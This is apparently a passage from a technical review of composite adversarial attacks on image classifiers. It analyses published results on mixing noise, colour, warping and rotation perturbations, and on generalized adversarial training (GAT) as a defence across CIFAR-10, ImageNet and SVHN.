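Tramèr and Boneh ran a milder version of this test in 2019. They also trained their models on the worst perturbation type for each image, but their affine attack splits one budget between the two types instead of allowing each its full budget. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, and evaluated each on 1,000 test images. Their rotation-translation (RT) attack allows rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in either direction.

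| Dataset and types | Ceiling for the union | Union | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity (0.3) and RT | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity (4/255) and RT | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity (4/255) and L1 (2000/255) | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The ceiling is the lower of the accuracies that two specialised models reach, each against the perturbation type it was trained on. A single model could match it only if learning to resist both types did not reduce its accuracy. Training on both types lowers accuracy to 5 to 8 points below this ceiling, and combining both types in one input lowers it by a further 3 to 21 points.

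On CIFAR-10, the affine attack with RT broke about 15% of the images that had survived the union, compared with 71% in the experiment by Rowe and colleagues. The gap is probably due mainly to the split budget, which weakens both parts of the attack. The experiments also differ in training method and noise attack, so the comparison does not isolate the budget's effect. The 15% figure may also be somewhat too high, because the attack's random draws can miss the most damaging rotations.

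The loss of 21 points on MNIST is surprisingly large for a split budget. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of noise-trained MNIST models reacts strongly only when a pixel passes about 0.3 or 0.7, which may explain the loss. Most pixels in a clean digit are 0 or 1, so noise of up to 0.3 cannot push them past either threshold. A rotation, however, blends neighbouring pixels and creates intermediate greys along the edges of the strokes. Noise of just over 0.1 can then push a pixel at 0.2 past the lower threshold. If the jointly trained model uses similar thresholds, a rotation would make it vulnerable to noise that it could otherwise ignore. Inspecting that model's first layer would test this conjecture.

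### Does mixing two kinds of noise add nothing?

Affine mixtures of L1 and L-infinity noise lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%, so at least 31 of the 1,000 images were classified correctly under every separate attack but misclassified under the mixture. Given the small sample, the true loss for this model and these attacks is probably between 2 and 4 points. Tramèr and Boneh conclude from the last row of their table that such mixtures are no stronger than the union, as their theorem for linear classifiers predicts, but these figures do not quite support that.

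The network may be non-linear enough near the 31 images for a mixture to succeed where neither type of noise can alone, or the separate attacks may have been too weak and a better one would have broken the same images without mixing. Weak attacks seem less likely to explain all 31, because after SLIDE had lowered accuracy against L1 noise to 63.1%, two further L1 attacks broke only six more images. But a mixed attack also searches for L-infinity noise and may try several splits between the two, so the extra search could still explain part of the gap.

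The two kinds of noise mostly break the same images. Of the 625 images that survive L1 noise, 611 also survive L-infinity noise. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation. But images that survive each perturbation separately can still be misclassified when the perturbations are mixed. In the union-trained model of Rowe and colleagues, the overlap between noise and RT was just as strong, yet mixing the two broke most of the remaining images.

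An attacker who has to split one budget between L1 and L-infinity noise appears to gain little from mixing them. The experiment covers only one model on one dataset, and it does not test an attacker who can use both budgets in full, who the linear theory predicts would be stronger.

### Colour changes, warping and noise

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* combines the colour attack ReColorAdv, the warping attack StAdv and L-infinity noise of up to 8/255, each at full budget. ReColorAdv can shift a colour by up to 0.06 along each axis of a colour space scaled from 0 to 1. Laidlaw and Feizi tuned the parameters of all three attacks jointly, with 300 steps per image. They trained ResNet-32 networks for CIFAR-10 on batches that were half clean and half adversarial images, and also attacked a wide residual network trained with TRADES.

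| Training | No attack | Colour | Warp | Noise | Colour + warp | Colour + noise | Warp + noise | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Colour | 88.7% | 45.8% | 3.6% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Warp | 82.7% | 8.0% | 26.2% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 84.8% | 50.6% | 16.0% | 30.6% | 11.7% | 8.9% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
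| Noise, with TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 26.6% | 53.6% | 17.5% | 22.0% | 8.6% | 5.7% |

Training on noise carried over to the other types better than training on colour or warping did. The noise-trained network was more accurate under the colour attack (50.6%) than the colour-trained network was (45.8%). Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that robustness transfers between colour changes and noise because both work pixel by pixel, while warping moves content from one pixel to another.

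For the TRADES model, the independent estimate and the measured accuracy compare as follows:

| Mixture | Independent estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Colour + warp | 18.7% | 17.5% |
| Colour + noise | 37.6% | 22.0% |
| Warp + noise | 16.9% | 8.6% |
| All three | 11.9% | 5.7% |

Colour and warping together do roughly as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, but every mixture with noise does considerably more. The noise-trained ResNet-32 shows the same pattern, with a measured accuracy of 8.9% under colour and noise against an estimate of 18.3%. Noise may add this extra damage because it has thousands of free parameters, which let an attacker fit it closely to whatever image the other changes produce.

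An imperfect search could also have understated the accuracy loss. Against a network trained on a mixture of colour changes and noise, the attack combining all three types reduced accuracy to 4.6%, while warping alone reduced it to 2.7%. The combined attack can reproduce any warp, so a good search would have reduced accuracy to 2.7% or lower.

### Semantic changes with noise

Hsiung and colleagues ran their composite adversarial attack (CAA) on models that others had trained without composite examples. The table gives CIFAR-10 results with scheduled order and the budgets from the first section. In their appendix, *Supplementary Material*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues also give the accuracy against each perturbation type alone. Among the five semantic changes, hue lowered accuracy the most for every model in the table.

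| Training | Network | No attack | AutoAttack (noise only) | Hue alone | Five semantic changes | Semantic changes and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | ResNet-50 | 95.2% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity noise | ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.2% | 70.8% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Perceptual, own features | ResNet-50 | 82.4% | 30.2% | 64.3% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | ResNet-50 | 71.6% | 28.8% | 53.2% | 12.2% | 2.5% |
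| Undefended | WideResNet-34 | 94.0% | 0.0% | 75.8% | 29.9% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34 | 84.9% | 52.5% | 65.7% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| AWP | WideResNet-34 | 85.4% | 56.2% | 67.5% | 7.9% | 1.7% |

AWP is a form of L-infinity adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights. The two perceptually trained models use a 2021 method by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, which replaces the noise budget with a limit on LPIPS, a distance between images that is computed from a neural network's internal activations and agrees fairly well with human judgement. One version uses the model's own activations and the other uses AlexNet's, an older network. The method is meant to make models robust to several kinds of perturbation at once, but it did no better here than ordinary training on noise. Both versions kept 2.5% accuracy against the full attack.

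Training on noise made models more vulnerable to mixtures of semantic changes. Against the five semantic changes, the undefended ResNet-50 kept 44.2% accuracy and the noise-trained one kept only 21.3%. Lower clean accuracy explains only a small part of this difference. Among images each model initially classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 53.6% for the undefended model and 75.5% for the noise-trained one. For the wide networks, the success rates were 68.3% without a defence and 90.5% with TRADES.

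Some of the weakness appears even with single perturbation types. A brightness change lowers the undefended ResNet-50's accuracy by 3 points and the noise-trained model's by 10. With TRADES, brightness and contrast changes each lower accuracy by about 15 points. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail that noise can alter, so it may rely more on the overall colour and brightness of large areas, which the semantic attacks change directly. This explanation is consistent with the conflicting training goals that *TaFD* describes, but the accuracy figures alone are not enough to establish the cause.

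The combined attacks again reduced accuracy more than the separate attacks would predict. If the five semantic changes caused errors independently, the noise-trained ResNet-50 would keep about 51% accuracy, or about 32% with noise added. Its measured accuracy was 21.3% without noise and 3.7% with it. Part of the difference may arise because each added perturbation type gives the attack another parameter to tune.

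On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, an undefended WideResNet-34 kept 68.7% accuracy against the five semantic changes, far more than on CIFAR-10. Changing a digit's colour doesn't change which digit it is, and hue shifts alone lowered accuracy only from 95.4% to 93.3%. The full attack still reduced accuracy to 0.2%.

For efficiency, Hsiung and colleagues used PGD for the noise step in these mixtures instead of the stronger AutoAttack. The difference can be large. The perceptually trained model that uses its own features scores 41.2% against 20-step PGD and 30.2% against AutoAttack. The full-attack figures are therefore likely too high, but most are so close to zero that a stronger attack could not lower them much.

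### From one type to six on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues added the perturbation types one after another, starting with hue. The noise budget is 4/255, and all three models are ResNet-50s. "Fast" stands for a form of adversarial training against L-infinity noise that takes less computation.

| Types in the attack | Undefended | L-infinity noise | L-infinity noise, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
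| None | 76.1% | 62.4% | 53.8% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 27.8% |
| Hue and saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% | 23.9% |
| The above, rotation and brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% | 7.0% |
| The above and contrast | 21.1% | 9.0% | 3.6% |
| The above and noise | 0.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

Hue lowers accuracy the most in this series. Adding rotation after hue and saturation reduced the undefended model's accuracy from 45.8% to 33.4%, although rotation on its own lowers it by only about 8 points. The noise-trained model is less accurate than the undefended one at every step until noise is added to the attack. Five semantic changes together reduce the noise-trained model's accuracy to 9.0%, compared with 33.5% under noise from 20-step PGD.

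Against the noise-trained model, pairs of perturbations succeeded more often than they would if their effects were independent. Noise alone broke 46.3% of the images the model had classified correctly, and hue alone broke 39.9%. If the two worked independently, they would together break 67.7%, but hue followed by noise broke 72.3%. Pairing noise with each of the other four semantic changes also beat the independent estimate, by 2 to 6 points. This fits the observation by Engstrom and colleagues that spatial changes and noise have a cumulative effect. The gap is wider for the full chain, which broke 95.5% of images, compared with an independent estimate of about 82%.

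### Does robustness to noise predict composite robustness?

Most published comparisons of robust models use AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget. These comparisons would still help a developer choose a model if models kept the same order under composite attacks. Hsiung and colleagues tested this by ranking the ten leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench by accuracy, once against AutoAttack and once against the composite adversarial attack (CAA). *CARBEN* reports a Spearman correlation between the two rankings of 0.16 for the semantic attack and 0.38 for the full attack.

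The later CVPR paper labels the first figure differently, giving 0.16 as the correlation between random and scheduled order and 0.38 as the one between scheduled order and AutoAttack. The *CARBEN* version is more plausible, because two versions of CAA that differ only in how they choose the order should rank models fairly similarly, and because the CVPR paper introduces its figures as a comparison between AutoAttack and CAA. The 0.16 is therefore weak evidence that the best model depends on whether the order is random or scheduled, as the previous section suggested it might.

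Even with the right label, ten models are too few for a firm conclusion. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.38 runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. The ten models are also all from the top of the same ranking, so their AutoAttack scores are probably close, and small differences can reorder them. The data rule out a near-perfect match between the rankings but not a moderately strong one.

Individual models show the mismatch better. The *CARBEN* web application has a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy against the full CAA. In July 2022, the top model on both the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lists was one that the *CARBEN* team had trained on CAA examples. The table shows the second- and third-place models, none of which were trained this way.

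| Dataset | Model | No attack | AutoAttack | Semantic | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-20, trained with generated images | 85.6% | 56.9% | 22.2% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16, trained with 100 million synthetic images | 88.7% | 66.1% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, trained on L-infinity noise | 62.4% | 28.9% | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2, trained on L-infinity noise | 68.4% | 38.1% | 9.8% | 1.3% |

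On both datasets, the model that is about 9 points more accurate against AutoAttack is less accurate against the full attack. Better noise training still helps, since both CIFAR-10 models keep several times the 1.5% accuracy that the TRADES model keeps against the full attack. But every model in the table would be unusable against an attacker with these budgets.

These results date from 2019 to 2023, and newer models may behave differently. Recent work on multiple attacks does not always include a composite test.

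*MultiRobustBench* (2023), a later benchmark for multiple attacks, criticises *CARBEN* for using global transformations, which it considers weaker than attacks such as StAdv and ReColorAdv that optimise over pixels. It concludes that it is unclear how well *CARBEN* reflects robustness to multiple attacks. The figures above partly support this criticism. ReColorAdv alone cut the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-32 to 3.0% on CIFAR-10, while all five semantic changes in CAA left an undefended ResNet-50 at 44.2%. The networks differ, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The objection is weaker when the attack also includes noise. Against noise-trained CIFAR-10 models, the full CAA left between 1.5% and 6.6% accuracy, and the combination of colour, warping and noise left between 2.2% and 5.7%.

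## Are composite attacks stronger only because they may change the image more?

An attacker with six full budgets can change an image far more than an attacker with one. A composite attack could therefore lower accuracy only because it changes the image more, as a larger noise budget would. Testing this requires holding the size of the change fixed and checking whether mixing perturbation types still makes the attack stronger.

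It is hard to measure how much a composite attack changes an image, because pixel distances fail as soon as the attack moves the image. Rowe and colleagues scaled, rotated and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set. The results still looked much like the originals, but none fell within the usual L1, L2 or L-infinity budgets. Researchers have instead measured the share of a budget used or distances that approximate human perception.

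### The same total budget

Affine attacks split one budget between perturbation types. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of L-infinity noise and RT still lowered the model's accuracy by almost ten points more than the union attack did, and a mixture of two kinds of noise lowered it by about three points more. If only the total budget mattered, neither mixture should have beaten the union attack.

For two kinds of noise, a fixed budget also limits the size of the change. Under any norm, β·r₁ + (1 − β)·r₂ is at most as large as the larger of r₁ and r₂. This bound need not hold when noise is combined with a rotation or shift. In the striped image from the first section, a one-pixel shift alters every value as much as a three-pixel shift, but leaves two thirds of the budget for noise. The gain with RT is therefore good but not conclusive evidence against the objection.

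### The same perceptual distance

Jordan and colleagues measured how different the attacked images looked from the originals. They used LPIPS, the distance based on a network's internal activations, and 1 − SSIM, where SSIM is the similarity score DASH also uses. Both are zero for identical images.

Their attacks on CIFAR-10 combined noise of up to 8/255, rotations of up to 7.5 degrees, shifts of up to 3.2 pixels, and a smooth warp that moves each pixel by up to 1.6 pixels. They tuned all the parameters together for at least 100 steps. Unlike in CAA, the order of the changes made little difference, perhaps because joint tuning lets each change adapt to the others.

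At full budgets, the mixtures were much stronger than their parts. A ResNet-32 trained on noise kept 38.1% accuracy against noise, 58.9% against rotations and shifts, and 18.7% against both. Its accuracy was 14.0% against warping alone and 5.4% against warping with noise. Accuracy against the mixtures may be lower partly because they can change the image more, so Jordan and colleagues also varied the limits and recorded the distances, using their best-defended network, which they had trained on noise and warping together. The table multiplies LPIPS by 1,000 and 1 − SSIM by 100, as they did.

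| Noise limit | Warp limit | Accuracy | LPIPS | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | none | 36.1% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| none | 1.6 pixels | 24.3% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8/255 | 0.4 pixels | 22.8% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 4/255 | 0.8 pixels | 28.2% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 2/255 | 1.6 pixels | 22.0% | 3.45 | 2.57 |
| 8/255 | 1.6 pixels | 9.7% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Adding a warp of at most 0.4 pixels to full-strength noise lowered accuracy by 13 points and slightly reduced both distances. This combination was about as strong as full warping alone, with roughly half the LPIPS distance.

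The row with 4/255 and 0.8 pixels halves both budgets, so it is an affine attack with β = 1/2. It was weaker than warping alone, but its images were closer to the originals than those of either single attack, which made the changes harder to see.

The attacker with more freedom changes the image less, probably because of the loss function. The loss that Jordan and colleagues mainly used gives no further reward once a wrong class leads, so an attack that succeeds early can stop changing the image. The distances therefore measure how much the attacker changed the image, not how much the rules allowed.

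Noise and warping also work in different parts of an image. Warping gives a pixel some of its neighbours' colour, so it changes little in a flat patch of sky and a lot along an edge. With the limits in the third row, noise can change a pixel more than warping can if the pixel differs from its neighbours by less than 10 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, while warping can change it more if an adjacent pixel differs by over 20. Jordan and colleagues prove that an image with both kinds of pixel has altered versions that only the mixture can produce.

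They also removed the limits and searched for the smallest LPIPS distance at which the noise-trained network failed. Every attack succeeded, at an average distance of 0.231 with noise alone and 0.158 with noise and warping, about a third less. However, unlimited noise can turn any image into any other, including every warped one, so the smallest possible distance is the same in both cases. Warping only helped the search find closer images.

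The attacker minimised LPIPS directly, so it may also have exploited weaknesses in that measure. But 1 − SSIM, which the attacker did not minimise, fell by about as much.

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* makes a similar comparison between the colour attack ReColorAdv, L-infinity noise and mixtures of the two. Laidlaw and Feizi varied the limits on both attacks and plotted LPIPS distance against the error rate. At a given error rate, a mixture had the lowest LPIPS distance, and in some cases adding the second attack reduced that distance.

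Their colour limit may be larger than they intended, though. They describe a shift of 0.06 as 3 units along each of the two colour axes of CIELUV, but their formula divides those axes by 200, so the shift is 12 units.

Both studies contradict the claim that mixing works only by making larger changes. However, they are small, each covering a single pair of perturbation types on CIFAR-10 and reporting average distances without error bars. Two tables by Jordan and colleagues give 36.7% and 36.1% for what appears to be the same noise attack on the same network, so small differences between rows mean little, but the 13-point drop is far larger than this 0.6-point gap. No comparable test seems to exist for the six types in CAA.

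These results apply to human viewers only to the extent that LPIPS matches human perception. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi asked people to judge images from five ordinary attacks (L2 and L-infinity noise, JPEG-based changes, warping and recolouring) and two of their own, each at three strengths. LPIPS agreed well with how visible the changes were. The five ordinary attacks each used a single perturbation type, so the study does not show whether LPIPS also tracks how visible the changes are when an image is recoloured, rotated and noisy.

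### Random changes of the same strength

An attacker chooses the angle, hue and brightness that do the most damage within the limits. Drawing these values at random from the same limits would show how much of the damage comes from the size of the changes and how much from the attacker's choice. If random mixtures did nearly as much damage as CAA, the model would be bad at handling odd-looking photographs in general.

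Hsiung and colleagues did not publish accuracy under random mixtures, where both the order and the strengths of the perturbations are random. Their comparison of random and scheduled orders still uses Comp-PGD to tune every strength. They generated images with random orders and random strengths only as training data. Measuring this baseline would take very little computation. Comp-PGD already starts each parameter at a random point in its interval, so running CAA with zero gradient steps would be enough.

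Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts are not a random baseline either. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), they looked for shifts that made the network fail with as little change in saturation as possible.

The closest data concern RT. Rowe and colleagues rotated and shifted 128 CIFAR-10 images by various amounts and measured how much a network's output scores changed. For an undefended network, the median change was close to zero as long as the angle in degrees plus the two shifts in pixels totaled 20 or less. But accuracy fell to 25.9% when they searched 300 combinations, with angles of up to 30 degrees, for the worst one.

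A typical rotation thus seems to do much less harm than one chosen by search. The comparison is rough because the median doesn't reflect the images that moved most, and the search covered larger angles.

### Should invisible noise have to share a budget?

Rowe and colleagues do not think the total budget must stay fixed, because they consider faint noise invisible on a rotated image. They judged this by looking at a figure of rotated images with and without noise, and did not run a study with human viewers.

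A good argument for this impression is that a rotated photograph is an ordinary input, since a photographer may tilt the camera. A model that withstands faint noise on upright photographs should therefore withstand it on tilted ones too. On this view, the rotation produces a new starting image, and the full noise budget applies to it.

The argument works only if the noise is invisible. On CIFAR-10, Rowe and colleagues used a noise budget of 0.031, about 8/255, which is hard to see. On MNIST they used 0.3, which can turn a black background visibly grey, so the argument does not justify full budgets there. It also doesn't extend to a chain of changes that are each plainly visible. Someone who accepts a brighter image and a rotated image may not recognise one that is brighter, rotated, recoloured and higher in contrast at once.

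### Do composite images keep their labels?

If an attack changes what a person would call the image, the classifier's answer is no longer an error. Hue is the clearest concern in CAA because its allowed range covers the whole colour circle. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for lemons and oranges, and a hue shift of about 30 degrees gives one the colour of the other.

Hosseini and Poovendran argue that an object keeps its structure when hue and saturation change but the brightness channel does not. The argument is persuasive for a car or a house number, where colour does not define the class, but weaker for fruit. It also does not cover CAA's other steps, which alter brightness and move pixels.

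Changing brightness and contrast can erase detail. If the attacker adds 0.2 to every pixel value and then multiplies by 1.3, every value above about 0.57 becomes 1, and any detail in the lighter parts disappears. If the attacker multiplies by 0.7 and then subtracts 0.2, every value below about 0.29 becomes 0, and the brightest value left is 0.5.

A network trained on composite examples can be used to check roughly how often attacks alter an image so much that its original label no longer applies. If the network still classifies an altered image correctly, the image has kept enough information for a correct answer. The following figures are for the ResNet-50 models that Hsiung and colleagues trained this way. Of the images each model classified correctly before the attack, they show the share it still classified correctly under attack.

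| Attack at full budget | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Hue alone | 98.4% | 82.3% |
| All five semantic changes, scheduled order | 80.2% | 65.4% |

On CIFAR-10, hue shifts hardly ever change an image so much that its label no longer fits. The effect on ImageNet is less clear. Up to 18% of the images could have stopped matching their labels, but the network may also have failed on images that a person would recognise.

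For comparison, the ResNet-50s trained only on L-infinity noise still correctly classified 24.5% of the images they initially got right on CIFAR-10 and 14.4% on ImageNet under the same five changes. CAA tunes its changes to each network, so the networks were not tested on identical images. Even so, images changed so much that their labels no longer fit can explain only a small part of the noise-trained models' failures.

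Composite attacks without a hue shift can also be stronger than noise alone. A mixture of brightness, contrast and noise lowered the TRADES model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.1%, compared with 55.8% under 20-step PGD noise alone. A mixture of hue, saturation and noise lowered it to 30.0%.

There is little direct evidence from people. For *SemanticAdv* (2019), an attack that edits attributes of an image, 77 participants saw pairs of original and altered images for two seconds and ranked them by how reasonable they looked. They preferred the altered image in 39% of trials, compared with 30% for a standard noise attack. A result of 50% would mean that they could not tell the difference. With a looser setting for the attack's target, the 39% rose to 45%. The study covered one kind of change and did not ask participants what the images showed. No published study appears to have asked people to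 name images after a composite attack.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Some researchers reduce the budgets when they combine types. Tramèr and Boneh split one budget between the types, and the 2023 evolutionary search halves a type's budget when the type appears twice. This is a sensible precaution, but a fixed rule such as halving does not guarantee equal visibility. In experiments by Jordan and colleagues, the full noise budget with a quarter of the warp budget was both stronger and slightly harder to see than half of each budget.

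To test whether mixing itself helps, researchers should raise the budget of the best single attack until its images look as altered to people as the mixture's do. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi used their human study to set limits of roughly equal visibility for individual perturbation types, and the same method would work for mixtures.

A fair comparison must also give each attack the same amount of search. With six perturbation types, CAA can take up to 300 gradient steps per image, while Hsiung and colleagues gave their PGD noise attack only 20. Part of CAA's advantage could come from the extra steps, and a union attack with 300 steps would show how much.

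For judging whether a model is safe to use, it matters less whether people can see the change than whether they would still label the image correctly. An attacker who can show a classifier a recoloured, tilted photograph has no reason to keep the change small as long as a person would still name it correctly. The budgets should therefore be the largest at which people still name the combined image correctly, and setting them requires a study of how people name such images, which is still missing.

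## How are models trained against composite attacks, and what does it gain?

The obvious response to composite attacks is to include composite examples in adversarial training. Two groups had published methods for this by 2022. Hsiung and colleagues trained on chains of five semantic changes and noise, while Rowe and colleagues trained on noise combined with rotations and translations.

### Generalized adversarial training

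Generalized adversarial training (GAT) solves the usual min-max problem over a larger set of images:

min over θ of the average of [ max over z in B(x; Ω; E) of L(θ, z, y) ].

Here Ω is the list of perturbation types, E is the list of their budgets, and B(x; Ω; E) contains every image that a composite attack can reach from x. The composite adversarial attack (CAA) approximates the inner maximum. One training step works as follows:

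1. Take a batch of images and choose one attack order for all of them. GAT-f shuffles the order, and GAT-fs uses CAA's scheduler.
2. Apply all six perturbation types in that order and tune each with seven Comp-PGD steps. The strengths differ from image to image.
3. Update the model's parameters on the resulting images.

One pass through the chain takes 42 gradient steps per image, compared with seven for noise alone at the same setting. Each batch uses only one order, but training still covers many. On CIFAR-10, with 2,048 images per batch, GAT-f draws about 3,700 orders over 150 epochs, or roughly five for each of the 720 possible orders.

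Hsiung and colleagues fine-tune a model that already withstands L-infinity noise. They found training from scratch unstable, which they attribute to the number of perturbation types. As evidence, they plot clean accuracy during training, and the fine-tuned models end up above most of those trained from scratch. They published robust accuracy only for the fine-tuned models, so their results do not show how much robustness training from scratch would lose.

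The training loss also made a large difference. Hsiung and colleagues compared TRADES with ordinary adversarial training, which uses the cross-entropy loss on attacked images. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy against CAA with scheduled order.

| Network | Loss | Five semantic changes | Semantic changes and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-50 | TRADES | 40.4% | 3.7% |
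| WideResNet-34 | Cross-entropy | 67.8% | 20.1% |
| WideResNet-34 | TRADES | 34.0% | 5.0% |

Against the full attack, the ResNet-50 fine-tuned with TRADES and the one trained on L-infinity noise alone both kept 3.7%. The reason is unclear. TRADES can work for composite training, since Rowe and colleagues used it successfully on two perturbation types. The weight β may matter, but the published comparison covers only one version of each loss.

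GAT needs a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, training with GAT-f on eight V100 GPUs took about 16 hours for a ResNet-50 and 28 hours for a WideResNet-34, or 128 and 224 GPU-hours. GAT-fs took 224 and 440 GPU-hours for the same models. On ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 took about three days on 64 GPUs, or roughly 4,600 GPU-hours. These figures exclude the training of the noise-robust model that GAT starts from.

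### What GAT gains and what it costs

The table compares GAT with the noise-trained model of the same architecture. The last two columns use CAA with scheduled order.

| Dataset and network | Training | No attack | AutoAttack (noise only) | Five semantic changes | Semantic changes and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | L-infinity noise | 87.0% | 49.2% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| | GAT-f | 82.3% | 38.7% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
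| | GAT-fs | 82.1% | 41.9% | 66.6% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | TRADES | 84.9% | 52.5% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| | GAT-f | 83.4% | 40.0% | 67.8% | 20.1% |
| | GAT-fs | 83.2% | 42.2% | 66.7% | 21.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | L-infinity noise | 62.4% | 28.9% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| | GAT-f | 60.0% | 20.9% | 38.9% | 11.8% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34 | TRADES | 90.3% | 44.2% | 34.7% | 10.6% |
| | GAT-f | 93.4% | 36.9% | 82.8% | 26.8% |
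| | GAT-fs | 93.6% | 38.2% | 83.7% | 28.2% |

GAT raises accuracy against the full attack by 15 to 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 9 on ImageNet, but lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 6 to 13 points. Clean accuracy falls by 1.5 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.4 on ImageNet, but rises by about 3 on SVHN.

The CVPR paper summarises the gains inconsistently. Its introduction gives 15 to 22 points for full attacks, while its results section gives 15 to 27 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 to 15 on ImageNet. The 27-point figure must include random-order attacks, because under scheduled order no adversarially trained model is more than 20.4 points behind.

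In the summary, GAT gains 45 to 60 points against semantic attacks on CIFAR-10 and 28 to 37 on ImageNet, but this leaves out undefended models, which withstand purely semantic attacks better than noise-trained models do. GAT gains only about 22 points over an undefended ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, the undefended ResNet-50 is more accurate than either GAT model under each of the five semantic changes applied alone, mainly because its clean accuracy is 95.2%, compared with about 82% for the GAT models. Under a contrast change, for example, its accuracy is 93.7%, compared with 79.5% for GAT-fs. The gap is smallest under a hue shift, at 81.8% against 80.6%. Among images that each model first classified correctly, hue shifts fooled the undefended model on 14.4% and GAT-fs on only 2.0%. GAT therefore makes the network less sensitive to hue, but the loss of clean accuracy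 cancels this benefit until the attacker combines several changes or adds noise.

### Why noise robustness falls

*TaFD* offers a partial explanation of why robustness to noise and robustness to colour changes compete. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If the noise budget is small, the worst noise raises the loss by an amount proportional to the size of g. A small colour change raises the loss only through the part of g that points along a colour direction, meaning a direction in which the image moves when its colours shift slightly. For small colour changes to have no effect on the loss, g must therefore be perpendicular to all those directions.

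The model must also respond to whatever distinguishes the classes. *TaFD* represents this with a task direction u and requires the gradient g to satisfy g·u ≥ C for some margin C. In a two-dimensional example where the horizontal axis is the colour direction, u = (0.6, 0.8) and C = 1, the shortest gradient that meets this requirement is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the gradient must also be perpendicular to the colour direction, the shortest one is (0, 1.25), which has length 1.25, so the worst small noise does 25% more damage.

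In general, the shortest gradient has length C/‖u‖ without the colour requirement and at least C/dist(u, V) with it, where dist(u, V) is the distance from u to the space V of colour directions. The requirement makes the shortest gradient longer whenever colour carries some of the information that separates the classes, and the increase grows as colour carries more of it. With u = (0.9, 0.44), the shortest gradient is about 2.3 times as long with the requirement as without it.

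The theorem assumes small changes and complete insensitivity to colour, but CAA's hue budget covers the whole colour wheel and GAT does not enforce exact insensitivity. It also predicts the direction of the effect but not its size on a real network. SVHN offers a rough check, since colour does not indicate which digit a photograph shows. GAT-fs lost 6 points under AutoAttack on SVHN, compared with 10 for the same architecture on CIFAR-10. The smaller loss fits the theory, but handling rotations, brightness and contrast also takes capacity away from handling noise, and the two datasets differ in many other ways.

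### Random order is nearly as good as scheduled order

Against the five semantic changes, GAT-f and GAT-fs are within about one point of each other on both CIFAR-10 networks. Scheduling helps more when the attack includes noise. Against the full attack, GAT-fs is more accurate than GAT-f by 3.0 points on the ResNet-50 and 1.8 points on the WideResNet-34. It is also 2 to 3 points more accurate under AutoAttack, so much of its advantage probably comes from withstanding noise better in general. A scheduler that tends to place the noise late would produce examples closer to those used in ordinary noise training, but Hsiung and colleagues do not report where the scheduler placed the noise.

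The ranges attached to these figures cover only part of the uncertainty. They are about 0.3 points on the full attack for the ResNet-50s and 0.0 for every model under AutoAttack. Separate training runs would hardly give identical AutoAttack scores, so the ranges must come from repeated attacks on the same trained model. Retraining might change the difference between GAT-f and GAT-fs by a point or more.

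For this modest gain, scheduling nearly doubles the training time. Hsiung and colleagues themselves used only random order on ImageNet to save computation.

### How much of the gain comes from simply showing the model odd colours?

In an appendix, Hsiung and colleagues report an ablation that separates the effect of the attack from the effect of seeing recoloured and rotated images. They applied random semantic perturbations to the CIFAR-10 training images, in random order and at random strengths, and then ran ordinary adversarial training against noise on the changed images. They tried three starting points for a WideResNet-34.

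| Training | No attack | Five semantic changes | Semantic changes and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES on unchanged images | 84.9% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| Random changes, from scratch | 84.9% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| Random changes, starting from an undefended model | 88.1% | 28.5% | 3.9% |
| Random changes, starting from the TRADES model | 85.4% | 47.5% | 9.8% |
| GAT-f | 83.4% | 67.8% | 20.1% |

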